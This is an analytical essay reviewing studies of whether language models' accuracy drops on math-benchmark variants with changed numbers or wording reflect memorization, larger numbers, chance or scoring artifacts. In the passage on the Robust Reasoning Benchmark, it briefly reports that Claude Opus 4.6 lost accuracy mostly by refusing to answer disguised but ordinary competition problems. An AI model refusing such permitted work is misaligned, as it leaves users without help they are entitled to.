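Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov reanalyzed the results for ICLR Blogposts in 2025. They note that each model's original score comes from only 100 questions. Phi-3.5-mini solved 88 of them, which by their method gives a 95 percent interval of about 80 to 93 percent. The model's average on the variants, 82.1 percent, lies inside this interval.

They then tested each model separately for a difference between originals and variants. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the model were equally good at both. By convention, a difference is significant if the p-value is below 5 percent. The difference was not significant for 21 of the 25 models. Gemma 7B, Phi-2 and the tuned Mistral 7B v0.1 did significantly worse on the variants, and Llama 3 8B did significantly better. The Gemma and Llama results come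 from the suspicious rows, which leaves only Phi-2 and Mistral.

The 21 other results are not good evidence that those models do as well on the variants as on the original problems. As with Model A, chance alone can produce a difference of about 8 points, so a real drop of 5 points would usually go unnoticed in a single model. Looking at several models together helps, because nearly all the differences are in the same direction. Ivanova and colleagues took one model from each of seven families and found a p-value of 4.7 percent using the largest model in each family and 7.8 percent using the smallest. They call this weak evidence that models do worse on the variants.

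Even that calculation treats the seven models as independent evidence, but they all answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions happen to have easier numbers than a typical variant, all seven models will score lower on the variants.

In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that they had used a different test, which compares a model's 50 variant scores with its original score and treats the original score as exact. On this test, nearly all the drops they examined are significant. They concede that the drops are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. In their view, an ideal reasoner either always solves a question or never does, like Model B. Their example is a student who can do the ten grade-school questions on a test but not the ten high-school ones, and so always scores half.

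A single run on the originals would be enough for that student, but not for the models in the experiment, which Mirzadeh and colleagues themselves argue are not ideal reasoners. They found that Gemma 2 9B missed some questions when only the names were changed, even though it had solved the originals. A model that can fail after such a small change can also solve some of the originals by luck, so its score on them is not exact.

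### Larger numbers than in the originals

The template for the toy problem is printed in the paper, and Ivanova and colleagues noticed that it cannot produce the original problem.

| Quantity | Original | Range in the template |
|---|---|---|
| Building blocks | 31 | 5 to 100 |
| Stuffed animals | 8 | 5 to 100 |
| Stacking rings | 9 | 5 to 100 |
| Bouncy balls (the answer) | 14 | 85 to 200 |
| All toys | 62 | 100 to 500 |

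To estimate how much this matters, they gave two small models a large number of plain additions, such as 147 + 562, and measured how accuracy falls as the numbers get longer. They used the result to estimate how often each model would get the three operations in the toy problem right, first with the template's ranges and then with ranges close to the original numbers. For Phi-3.5-mini the estimates are:

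| Operation | Template's ranges | Ranges near the original |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks plus animals | 94.9 | 95.5 |
| Adding the rings | 94.1 | 95.4 |
| Working out the balls | 92.0 | 95.0 |
| All three correct | 82.1 | 86.6 |

The last row is the product of the three above it. So even if Phi-3.5-mini always chose the right operations, the larger numbers would lower its score by 4.5 points on this problem. Its actual drop over all 100 templates was 5.9 points. For the tuned Llama 3 8B, which is better at addition, the estimated drop is 0.8 points, and its actual score did not drop.

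The match is close, but it rests on one template out of 100. The percentages are also estimates from plain additions rather than measurements on the word problem, whose last operation is a subtraction.

Mirzadeh and colleagues have evidence against harder numbers as the main cause. They say they kept the numbers close to the originals, and they checked the equations in the tuned Gemma 2 9B's solutions, finding 98.9 percent correct on GSM8K and 98.3 percent on the variants. If a solution contains four equations and errors are independent, all four would be correct 95.7 percent of the time on GSM8K and 93.4 percent on the variants. That difference would explain about 2 points of this model's 8-point drop. Larger numbers could therefore account for most of the drop in one model and only a small part of it in another.

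### Twenty models tested again

Długosz and colleagues reran the experiment in 2026 with 20 of the open models. They left out GPT-4o and the other closed models, and their models have at most 27 billion parameters. Their analysis starts from the odds of a correct answer, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. For each language model they fit the equation

log(odds of a correct answer) = bₜ + β × V

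where bₜ is the baseline for template t, V is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original, and β measures the effect of being a variant. Statisticians call this a mixed-effects model because bₜ varies from template to template while β is the same for all.

The result is easiest to read as an odds ratio, which is e raised to the power β. A ratio of 1 means no effect. Phi-3.5-mini has a ratio of 0.33, so its odds of solving a variant are a third of its odds of solving the original. If it solves the original form of a template 90 percent of the time, its odds fall from 9 to 3 on a variant, and its chance of success falls to 75 percent.

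In the rerun, 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and the average drop over all 20 was 5.3 points. The drop was significant for 8 models. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20 tests, and after a correction for the number of tests, only Phi-2's drop remained significant. The correction is strict, and 19 drops out of 20 is a lopsided result. But many of the models are closely related, and all of them answered the same original problems, so the 19 drops count as far fewer than 19 independent findings.

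The rerun also supports the suspicion about copied rows. The plain Gemma 7B scored 48.0 percent on the originals and 47.7 on the variants, so its drop shrank from 24.4 points to 0.3. Llama 3 8B, which had seemed to gain 13.6 points, lost 7.6 in the rerun.

Długosz and colleagues next compared all the whole numbers in the question texts. The numbers in the variants are larger, and the difference is far too big to be due to chance. The share of numbers below a given size is up to 12 percentage points higher in the originals. This contradicts Mirzadeh and colleagues' statement that the range of numbers does not increase significantly, although they had counted the digits of answers and intermediate results, not the numbers in the questions.

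To separate the two effects, Długosz and colleagues added a term for the size of the numbers to the equation for the 8 models with significant drops. They also had those models answer in Python code for a computer to run, as in PAL. They tried two prompts for this, a simple one and one that made the model list the given quantities first.

| Model | Change, steps in words | Odds ratio | Odds ratio, adjusted for number size | Change, simple code | Change, structured code |
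|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | −20.3 | 0.23 | 0.31 | +3.6 | −2.2 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1, tuned | −8.5 | 0.50 | 0.66 | +2.4 | −2.9 |
| Gemma 7B, tuned | −8.2 | 0.50 | 0.58 | −6.4 | −2.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −7.9 | 0.43 | 0.40 | −2.2 | −0.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | −7.6 | 0.33 | 0.59 | −4.4 | −2.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | −7.6 | 0.49 | 0.45 | +7.1 | +0.9 |
| Gemma 2B | −7.0 | 0.42 | 0.49 | −0.6 | −2.6 |
| Mathstral 7B | −6.9 | 0.47 | 0.49 | +3.9 | +1.6 |

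(Changes are in percentage points, from originals to variants.)

After the adjustment, the drop was still significant for four models, Phi-2, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Mathstral. It was not significant for the other four, but larger numbers do not necessarily explain their whole drop. The ratio for Gemma 2B moved only from 0.42 to 0.49, which was enough to make its drop no longer significant at the 5 percent level. Phi-3.5-mini shows the clearest effect of larger numbers. Its estimated drop shrank by about half on the logarithmic scale, which fits what Ivanova and colleagues calculated for the same model from the toy problem.

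The drop nearly disappears when the models write their steps in code. On average, the 8 models lost 9.2 points with steps in words, but gained 0.4 with the simple code prompt and lost 1.3 with the structured one. The size of the numbers no longer had a significant effect with either code prompt.

Running the calculation on a computer can explain only the last few points of the improvement. Długosz and colleagues also tried two new prompts that kept the steps in words and left the sums to the models, and the average drop was already down to 4.0 and 3.2 points. The 8 models were also in this comparison because their first drops were large, so regression to the mean would make a second measurement smaller anyway. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the models had the right method all along and only needed a calculator.

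Phi-2 provides the strongest evidence that a calculator helps. With steps in words, its score fell from 60.0 percent on the original problems to 39.7 percent on the variants. With simple code, it rose from 63.0 to 66.6 percent, so Phi-2 can clearly translate the variants into operations. Długosz and colleagues conclude that its weakness is arithmetic. Oddly, though, adjusting for number size moved its odds ratio only from 0.23 to 0.31. Their measure of size may be too crude, since it ignores fractions, decimals and carrying, as they acknowledge. Phi-2 may also have remembered calculations from the original problems. It also left many questions blank with the original prompt, but not with the other two prompts in words.

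Długosz and colleagues find no explanation for the drop in Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral except patterns learned from the training data. This argument by elimination is not strong, because the drop in both models stopped being significant when the prompt changed. They concede that models whose drop disappears with a new prompt may just be extremely sensitive to formatting.

### Errors of calculation and errors of method

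A more direct approach is to examine the error behind each wrong answer. Yang, Yamada and Tokunaga did this in their 2025 paper *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs to Numerical Variations in Mathematical Reasoning*, using a data set called GSM-ALT. They wrote templates for 92 problems from the GSM8K training split and generated 2,000 variants of each, half with numbers from 1 to 99 and half with numbers from 1 to 9,999.

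In their example, Fabian buys 5 kilograms of apples at $2 per kilogram and 3 packs of sugar, each costing $1 less than a kilogram of apples. He pays $13. The general formula for the total is x × z + (z − p) × y, where x is the number of kilograms of apples, y the number of packs of sugar, z the price of a kilogram of apples and p the difference in price.

To classify an error, another language model replaces the numbers in the wrong solution with these letters, and software compares the resulting formula with the correct one. If the formula is right, the model made a calculation error. If it is wrong, the error was in the method, whether or not the sums were also wrong. Averaged over six models, the error rates, as percentages of all answers, were:

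| Type of error | Originals | Numbers up to 99 | Numbers up to 9,999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation only | 3.6 | 27.4 | 54.7 |
| Method | 10.9 | 16.6 | 23.0 |

Most errors on the original problems were in method, while most on the variants were in calculation. Calculation errors account for about four fifths of the increase in errors for both ranges. Even the strongest model, Llama 3.1 70B, fell from 97.8 percent accuracy to 81.9 and then 35.5.

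Yang and colleagues describe the numbers up to 99 as similar in range to those in GSM8K and take the drop there as a sign of weakness. The similarity is hard to accept for Fabian's problem, which originally needs no multiplication harder than 5 × 2. A permitted variant could have him buy 47 kilograms of apples at $68 per kilogram and 35 packs of sugar that each cost $29 less, for a total of $4,561.

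Method errors also became more common in all six models, but some of this increase is probably due to misclassification. The language model that replaced the numbers with letters succeeded only about 90 percent of the time, and a failure could make a sound method look wrong. If one in ten slips were counted as method errors for this reason, that would account for almost half of the increase. The rest, about 3 points for the smaller numbers and 6 for the larger ones, would still be real.

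In *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Safal Shrestha, Minwu Kim and Keith Ross report the same tendency. Their test, GSM-Ranges, replaces the numbers in GSM8K questions with numbers from several ranges, and they counted logical errors separately from slips. The rate of logical errors rose by up to 14 percentage points as the numbers grew. Models also often failed at calculations inside a word problem that they could do correctly when given those calculations alone.

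### Whether a slip is a failure of reasoning

Ivanova and colleagues divide solving a word problem into two steps, translating the text into operations and carrying them out, and count only the first as reasoning. Długosz and colleagues agree that arithmetic mistakes are not reasoning errors. Mirzadeh and colleagues are closer to this view than the dispute suggests, since they also say they wanted to test logic rather than arithmetic. They differ mainly in expecting arithmetic slips to be very rare in problems this simple, as they are for people with pen and paper.

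Sometimes one answer contains both kinds of error. Długosz and colleagues print a response by the tuned Mistral 7B v0.1 to the variant with 238 toys. The model adds 71, 47 and 30 and gets 158 instead of 148. It then subtracts 238 from 158, gets −80 and concludes that the problem contains an error. If it had subtracted 158 from 238, it would have answered 80 instead of the correct 90, and the addition would have been its only mistake.

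For a test that looks for shortcuts and fragile reasoning, slips caused by larger numbers should not count. They show that a model is bad at long sums, which one can find out much more easily by giving it long sums. (Someone who relies on the model to work out a bill will care about the total and not about the type of error.)

Ignoring every arithmetic slip, however, could hide memorization, which the test is partly meant to detect. A model that slips on the variants but not on originals with equally large numbers may have remembered the original calculations. Larger numbers also seem to make models choose wrong operations more often, so the two kinds of error are not independent. It is better to keep the numbers in the variants about as hard as those in the originals and count all errors.

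### What ReasonAgain did not control

ReasonAgain covers many more problems than GSM-Symbolic, so chance is not a serious concern for its results. GPT-4o's drops of 18 points on GSM8K and 34 on MATH are more than eight times their standard errors, even if the five variants of each problem count as a single observation.

The size of the numbers is a serious problem for ReasonAgain, because GPT-4o chose them without any rule about size. GSM-ALT tested one of the same models, Llama 3.1 8B, which solved 88 percent of the originals in both experiments. The model lost 19 points on ReasonAgain's variants and 28 on the GSM-ALT variants with numbers up to 99. Calculation errors accounted for 22 of those 28 points, and errors of method for the other 6. A drop as large as ReasonAgain's can therefore come mostly from calculation errors.

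The results for GPT-4o are even harder to reconcile with a failure of reasoning. It solved 94.9 percent of the GSM-Symbolic variants but only 75.7 percent of ReasonAgain's GSM8K variants. Memorized answers cannot explain this difference, since both scores are for variants. Wrong gold answers explain part of it. If 8 percent of the gold answers are wrong, a model that solves 94.9 percent of the variants would score about 87 percent. The other 12 points or so probably come from harder numbers, faults in the rewritten questions, or wrong gold answers that the experts missed. Harder problems are an unlikely cause, since ReasonAgain's filters favor easy ones.

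Yu and colleagues could have tested some of these explanations with little extra work. They could have required new numbers with as many digits as the old ones, or had the models answer in code. They could also have asked GPT-4o to rewrite each question with its original numbers, because any drop on those versions would have to come from the new wording.

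## Whether newer models and harder mathematics show the same drop

ReasonAgain tested models from 2024, and most of the open models that Długosz and colleagues retested in 2026 are about as old. Later experiments cover newer models, and some use competition problems much harder than anything in GSM8K.

### Three newer models on grade-school problems

The test closest to ReasonAgain is the 2026 experiment by Barker and colleagues, which also relies on extracted programs. They tested GPT-OSS with 120 billion parameters, a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 70 billion, and Gemma 4 with 31 billion. They made one variant per problem, and only for problems that GPT-OSS had solved.

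| Model | Collection | All originals | Originals that GPT-OSS solved | Variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | GSM8K | 94.25 | 100 | 87.84 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GSM8K | 82.95 | at most 88.0 | 80.60 |
| Gemma 4 | GSM8K | 81.35 | at most 86.3 | 74.18 |
| GPT-OSS | MAWPS | 95.94 | 100 | 98.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MAWPS | 88.43 | at most 92.2 | 96.62 |
| Gemma 4 | MAWPS | 94.47 | at most 98.5 | 98.25 |
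| GPT-OSS | MultiArith | 98.83 | 100 | 100.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MultiArith | 95.67 | at most 96.8 | 98.25 |
| Gemma 4 | MultiArith | 97.83 | at most 99.0 | 98.42 |

(Scores are percentages. The limits in the fourth column follow from the number of originals each model solved.)

Barker and colleagues report drops on GSM8K of 12.16 points for GPT-OSS, 19.40 for DeepSeek-R1 and 25.82 for Gemma 4. They report no drop larger than 3.38 points on the two simpler collections. As discussed earlier, these drops are measured from 100 percent. The correction that more than halves Gemma 4's drop reduces DeepSeek-R1's drop on GSM8K to at most about 7 points.

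On MAWPS, the choice of baseline reverses the result for DeepSeek-R1. The model solved 96.62 percent of the variants, which Barker and colleagues report as a drop of 3.38 points from a baseline of 100 percent. But DeepSeek-R1 can have solved at most 92.2 percent of the originals that GPT-OSS solved, so it probably improved by at least 4 points.

New numbers should not make a model better at elementary problems, but the running times suggest a possible explanation for the apparent improvement. On MultiArith, all three models took about five times as long per original question as per variant, although the variants cover 96 percent of the problems GPT-OSS had solved. The two runs probably differed in hardware, settings or the length of the answers. Barker and colleagues acknowledge that a long answer may be cut off or hard for the grading software to read, and can then look like a reasoning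 error.

If the software missed correct answers, that would also explain the low scores on the GSM8K originals. DeepSeek-R1 solved 83 percent of them and Gemma 4 solved 81 percent, while Llama 3.1 8B, an older and much smaller model, solved 88 percent of the originals in ReasonAgain. If the software missed many correct answers to the originals but few to the variants, the true drops for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 4 are larger than the table shows.

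### How much wrong gold answers could explain

About 6.4 points of GPT-OSS's drop remain after allowing for regression to the mean, more than chance is likely to produce. Barker and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but with 732 variants, the 95 percent interval for GPT-OSS's score is about plus or minus 2.4 points.

Wrong gold answers could account for the rest. GPT-OSS would fall from 94.25 to 87.84 percent if about 7 percent of the gold answers (50 of 732) were wrong. Explaining DeepSeek-R1's drop would take an error rate of about 8 percent, and Gemma 4's about 14 percent. Experts who checked ReasonAgain found errors in 8 percent of its GSM8K cases. Barker and colleagues use stricter checks, so their error rate should be lower. However, their final audit is a set of automatic rules, and they don't report having people solve a sample of the variants to check the answers.

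GPT-OSS matched the gold answer on 643 variants, so at most 89 gold answers are wrong, unless it made the same mistake in both the program and its own answer. That could happen, because GPT-OSS also wrote the programs.

As with ReasonAgain, the models' answers to individual variants would settle much of this. GPT-OSS missed 89 variants, DeepSeek-R1 missed 142 and Gemma 4 missed 189. If their errors were independent, all three models would miss only four or five of the same variants. If they instead missed the same 50 and gave matching answers, that would point to a faulty answer key. Barker and colleagues publish only the totals and leave a systematic error analysis to future work.

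They attribute the difference between GSM8K and the simpler collections to longer and more varied problems. Two of their printed variants show why length matters. In the one from MAWPS, Mrs. Hilt walks 25 feet to a water fountain five times, and solving the problem takes one multiplication. In the one from GSM8K, Nathan rents tablecloths and place settings and buys roses and lilies for 25 tables at his wedding. The problem has eight numbers and takes seven operations. A model that gets each operation right 98.5 percent of the time would solve Mrs. Hilt's problem 98.5 percent of the time and Nathan's 90 percent of the time.

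The same difference affects the answer key. GPT-OSS has to find and replace two numbers in the Mrs. Hilt problem and up to eight in the Nathan problem, so it has more chances to leave one wrong in the Nathan problem. The near-perfect scores on MAWPS and MultiArith show that newer models can handle new numbers in short problems and that the procedure makes very few faulty variants when the problems are simple.

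### Clauses that should not matter

In the best-known result from GSM-Symbolic, Mirzadeh and colleagues added to each question a clause that seems relevant but should not affect the answer. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9 percent on questions with only the numbers changed to 63.0 percent with the extra clause, and other models lost even more.

A rerun in 2026 tested GPT-4o again, along with two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their questions with added clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a new clause for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, ten from each template, and 945 were usable. Benjamin Sturgeon posted the data set on Hugging Face.

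With all 945 clauses, the drop was almost the same as in 2024. But many of them were not clearly irrelevant. For example, a clause added to one question about a basketball player stated that a later review had changed three of his 3-point baskets to 2-pointers. A reader could reasonably subtract three points, but the result would not match the answer key.

GPT-5.5 then sorted the clauses and judged only 117 of them, or 12 percent, truly irrelevant. One of these mentions a discount for buying at least 50 anchors when the customer buys fewer. On the 117 questions with these clauses, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of the drops was statistically significant.

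GPT-4o is the most informative of the three because it was also run on the original test. The same version of the model lost 32 points on that test in 2024 but almost nothing on the filtered questions. The improvement must therefore come from the questions rather than from better models. The filter removed either ambiguous clauses or difficult ones.

Both explanations are plausible. A filter that keeps only clauses a language model labels as irrelevant may also keep mainly those that language models easily ignore. Claude Opus 4.6, which also labeled the clauses, accepted 36 percent of them, three times as many as GPT-5.5, and the two agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict. Still, the drops were indistinguishable from zero with either set of labels, so the result is less likely to depend on which model did the labeling. The smaller set has too few questions to rule out a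 modest effect. Two extra errors in 117 questions are a drop of 1.7 points, but they are compatible with a true drop of up to about 6 points.

This rerun provides little evidence about the effect of changing numbers. It compares questions with and without an added clause, but both versions already have new numbers, and neither is compared with the original GSM8K problems. The number-changed questions are reported to be close to saturated, meaning that the models solve nearly all of them. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) also changes the text around the 100 GSM-Symbolic problems and keeps their numbers. In that experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash performed well with extra context that often led GPT-4o mini to wrong answers.

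### Competition problems with new numbers

*VAR-MATH* changes the numbers in 100 problems from American high-school competitions. Forty come from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), and 30 each from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a harder contest for students who do well in the AMC. People turned 86 of the 100 into templates and derived a general answer for each by hand.

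In one template, the problem is to find the area of the region where ||x| − a| + ||y| − a| ≤ a. The region consists of four squares standing on their corners, each with an area of 2a², so the total area is 8a². The answer is 8 in the original problem, where a is 1, and 72 when a is 3. A model has to solve up to five such versions.

Not every template is a good test of memorization. Another problem asks for the acute angle between lines with slopes 2 and 1/3, which is 45 degrees. The template allows three values for one slope and calculates the other so that the angle stays at 45 degrees. A model that has memorized the answer to the original will pass every version. Other templates can produce variants with harder calculations than the original problem. One sum of cubes has 18 terms in the original and up to 38 in a variant.

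The experiment covers 13 models. Most of the small ones were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and is rewarded for its answers. Earlier experiments found that such training can raise benchmark scores even when the rewards are random, and *VAR-MATH* was designed to test whether the higher scores reflect better reasoning.

| Model | AMC originals | AMC variants | AMC, all variants right | AIME 2025 originals | AIME 2025 variants | AIME 2025, all variants right |
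|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.9 | 22.7 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| Light-R1-7B-DS | 78.6 | 75.8 | 54.9 | 32.7 | 30.3 | 17.1 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 92.3 | 85.7 | 69.8 | 37.3 | 32.2 | 21.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 96.4 | 81.5 | 75.2 | 61.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 100.0 | 98.6 | 93.6 | 82.6 | 75.7 | 61.6 |
| SEED-THINK-v1.6 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 81.7 | 75.3 | 58.8 |
| OpenAI o4-mini-high | 100.0 | 98.2 | 93.4 | 93.4 | 87.0 | 76.7 |

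The abstract gives average declines of 47.9 percent on AMC, 58.8 percent on AIME 2024 and 72.9 percent on AIME 2025. These are relative declines from original accuracy to all-variants accuracy, and they cover only the six smallest models. The abstract describes these models as trained by reinforcement learning, but one of them, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, is the base model. The average decline from original accuracy to variant accuracy for the same six models is between 14 and 16 percent on each set.

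Light-R1-7B-DS is the clearest example of a drop that comes from the scoring rule. It solved 40.8 percent of the AIME 2024 originals and 40.6 percent of the variants, so the new numbers made almost no difference on average. But it solved every variant for only 23.8 percent of the problems, and *VAR-MATH* reports this as a relative drop of 41.7 percent.

Accuracy is lower on the variants than on the original problems in all 39 comparisons. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is the best candidate for memorization, since it lost 14 points on AMC, well over a third of its original score. The four strongest models lost less than 2 points on AMC, 3 to 5 on AIME 2024 and 6 to 7 on AIME 2025.

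The drop is smallest on the oldest contest and largest on the newest. If the strongest models had mainly memorized the originals, the drop should be larger on the older contests, whose problems had been public for longer. Difficulty fits the pattern better, because AMC problems are easier than AIME problems. A model that can solve a problem with any numbers will show no drop on it, but a model that only just solves the original may fail when the numbers are harder.

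A drop of 6 or 7 points on 30 problems is about two problems. All four models answered the same originals, so two templates with awkward numbers or a wrong formula could lower all four scores. *VAR-MATH* gives standard deviations of 2 to 3 points for these models on AIME 2025, but these don't include the larger uncertainty from having only 30 problems.

Two details of the experiment are also unclear. The strong models supposedly answered each question only once, but one run on 30 problems cannot produce a score of 81.5 percent, since 24 correct answers give 80 percent and 25 give 83.3. The number of questions also doesn't match the number of templates. Five versions of each of the 24 AIME 2024 templates would make 120 questions, but the set has 126. The AIME 2025 set has five more than its 25 templates would produce. In both sets, the number of extra questions equals the number of problems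 without a template, so the sets probably include those problems unchanged. If so, the reported drops are slightly too small.

### Problems from a university competition

The hardest problems in this kind of test come from the William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition, an annual contest for university students in North America. One benchmark collects 522 Putnam problems, each with a single final answer. Its developers wrote programs that vary 100 of them by changing the numbers, variable names and wording.

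In one problem from 2011, the solver must count the points with whole-number coordinates from 0 to 2011 that cannot be the end of a certain kind of spiral. The answer is 10,053. The variant changes 2011 to 4680 and renames x and y as w and v, and its answer is 23,398. Both answers are five times the largest coordinate, minus 2. The hard part is finding which points to count, and that doesn't change, so larger numbers are a much weaker explanation for a drop here than in a grade-school problem.

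The developers ran each model five times on the 100 originals and on new sets of variants. The average scores for eight of the 21 models are:

| Model | Originals | Variants |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 51 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 32B | 33 | 24 |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 22 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 23 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama | 19 | 7 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, tuned | 18 | 14 |
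| Llama 3.1 8B | 6 | 7 |

Eighteen of the 21 models scored lower on the variants, two scored the same, and Llama 3.1 8B scored one point higher. The average drop was about 4.5 points. For o1-preview, GPT-4o and the 32B model, the 95 percent confidence intervals for the two scores do not overlap. The developers conclude that contamination had raised the original scores.

The published summary gives o1-preview's drop as 19.6 points from 41.9 percent, but that starting score covers all 522 problems, and only 100 of them have variants. On those 100, the model fell by 8 points. At least two of the percentage drops in the discussion are also too high because they are calculated relative to the lower score. GPT-4o's fall from 30 to 22 appears as 36 percent, but it is 27 percent of the original score.

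The intervals have the same weakness as the standard deviations in *VAR-MATH*, because all five runs used the same 100 originals. The new wording is another possible cause, since no condition changed only the numbers.

The developers also deliberately contaminated a model by training it on the original problems, an experiment that most other groups have not run. The training raised the model's accuracy from 23 to 80 percent on the originals and from 12 to 33 percent on the variants, so the gap grew from 11 to 47 points. This confirms that the test can detect heavy memorization of the originals. But memorizing solutions can also raise accuracy on the variants, presumably because the same solution often works with new numbers. High variant accuracy therefore does not prove that a model never saw the original problem.

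No model in the table has a gap close to 47 points, so it is unlikely that any of them had memorized most of the 100 problems as thoroughly as the model deliberately trained on them. Less contamination could still explain part of an 8-point drop.

### Changed text and the newest models

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, avoid the problem of harder numbers by keeping the original ones. They take the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems and disguise the text in 13 ways, for example by reversing the order of the words or writing the letters in a zigzag across several lines. In nearly all cases, the prompt explains how to recover the original. Averaged over the disguises, GPT-5.4 lost 3 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8 percent, while the open models lost up to 54 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52 percent, mostly because it refused to answer.

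These results show that some models from early 2026 can still solve a competition problem when it is rewritten in very unfamiliar text. They do not show whether a model can solve the problem with different numbers, because a model that deciphers the text could still answer correctly from memory. A low score is also ambiguous, since a model may be able to solve the problem but fail to decipher the text.

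The experiments described above do not include the newest models, such as GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, which are all dated November 2026 on the leaderboard of ARC Prize, an organization that tests AI systems on abstract puzzles. The strongest models in *VAR-MATH* date from 2025, and the strongest in the Putnam experiment from 2024. The 2025 models' scores on AMC problems barely fell when the numbers changed. It is still unknown whether the late-2026 models do as well on altered AIME and Putnam problems.

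## What an accuracy drop is evidence for

Yu and colleagues conclude from their results that models "do not truly understand the reasoning process behind math questions." The scores alone don't establish this. They don't even establish the weaker claim that a model reached some of its original answers by a shortcut or by fragile reasoning. That weaker claim needs five premises:

1. The extracted program captures the reasoning that the problem requires, as most of ReasonAgain's programs did when experts checked them.
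2. The variants are valid, so a careful reader would arrive at the gold answer.
3. The variants are as hard as the originals, which is doubtful whenever the numbers have grown.
4. The drop is larger than chance would produce, as it is for GPT-4o in ReasonAgain.
5. No other explanation fits the wrong answers as well.

Even a perfect set of variants would not settle the last premise, because an accuracy score shows how many answers are wrong but not what caused the errors.

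### Five explanations for a wrong answer

In the variant of the carrot problem, Vanessa picks 18 and her mother 15, and 20 are good, so 13 are bad instead of the original 7. A model can miss this variant in several ways, and the wrong number is often a clue to which one it was. (The second row of the table needs a different problem, the one about Eliza's overtime pay.)

| Explanation | Example of a wrong answer | Test |
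|---|---|---|
| Recalled answer | 7, the answer to the original | Count the wrong answers that equal the old gold answer |
| Recalled method that no longer fits | $340 instead of $350 for Eliza's 35-hour week | Compare changes that keep the method with changes that break it |
| Mixed-up quantities | 23, from 18 + 20 − 15 | Run the program with its inputs swapped and look for matches |
| Calculation slip | 12, from 33 − 20 | Check the formula with letters in place of the numbers, or have the model answer in code |
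| Answer in the wrong format | 33, if the software takes the last number of "13 of the 33" | Have a person read the outputs |

A recalled answer is the clearest case of a shortcut. Counting how often a wrong answer equals the old gold answer tests for this with almost no extra work. Yu and colleagues must have had the data for this count, but they do not report it. Some matches would not come from recall. A miscalculation can produce the old number by chance, and a phrase left over from the original, as in the problem about chairs, can make the old answer correct. As a check on its edited questions, *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports a similar figure for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of answers that stay the same after the numbers in a question change.

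If the model instead recalls the method from the original problem, its accuracy should not drop on variants that need the same steps. It should make errors only where the new numbers require different steps, as when Eliza works fewer than 40 hours.

A model that mixes up quantities has fragile reasoning, because every version of a problem needs the same steps and the model gets them right only for some versions. Długosz and colleagues tested for such mix-ups with a prompt whose worked examples list the given quantities under a heading before the solution. The result is hard to interpret because, for six of the eight models with significant accuracy drops, the drop also stopped being significant with a prompt that only reworded the examples, so listing the quantities may not have been what helped.

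Answers in the wrong format cause a drop only if the new answers are harder to read than the old ones, for instance because a whole number has become a long decimal.

Golsefid keeps the numbers and the gold answer unchanged, and argues that any change in accuracy then reflects fragility rather than a dispute about the answer key. But chance and formatting can also change accuracy.

### New problems of the same difficulty

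If models have memorized GSM8K, they should do worse on new problems of the same kind. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 such problems, without help from any language model.

The team worked to make GSM1k as hard as GSM8K. It asked for the same mix of solution lengths, had other people solve every problem, and discarded about a third of the problems because the two answers differed. It then dropped problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K. People shown four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the GSM1k problem 22 percent of the time, when guessing would give 20 percent. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k may be slightly easier.

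These are some of the results in the revised version of the paper, as percentages:

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k |
|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6 | 75.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, tuned | 75.2 | 69.0 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 89.8 | 89.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 |

Yi-6B-Chat had the largest drop, at 8 points. Zhang and colleagues also had people read some models' badly formatted answers, and this did not change the findings much.

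GPT-4o lost only 0.2 points on GSM1k, a set of new problems whose answers it could not have memorized. Memorized answers therefore probably don't explain the 18 points it lost on ReasonAgain's GSM8K variants. However, GSM1k is modeled on GSM8K's test split, while ReasonAgain's problems seem to come from the training split, which a model may know better.

Memorization seems to contribute to the accuracy drop in some of the smaller models. Zhang and colleagues calculated the probability each model gives to the text of the GSM8K test problems, assuming that a model gives higher probability to text from its training data. Models that gave these problems a higher probability tended to have larger drops. The link is loose, and its strength is unclear because the paper reports 0.36 as the correlation in one place and as the square of the correlation in another.

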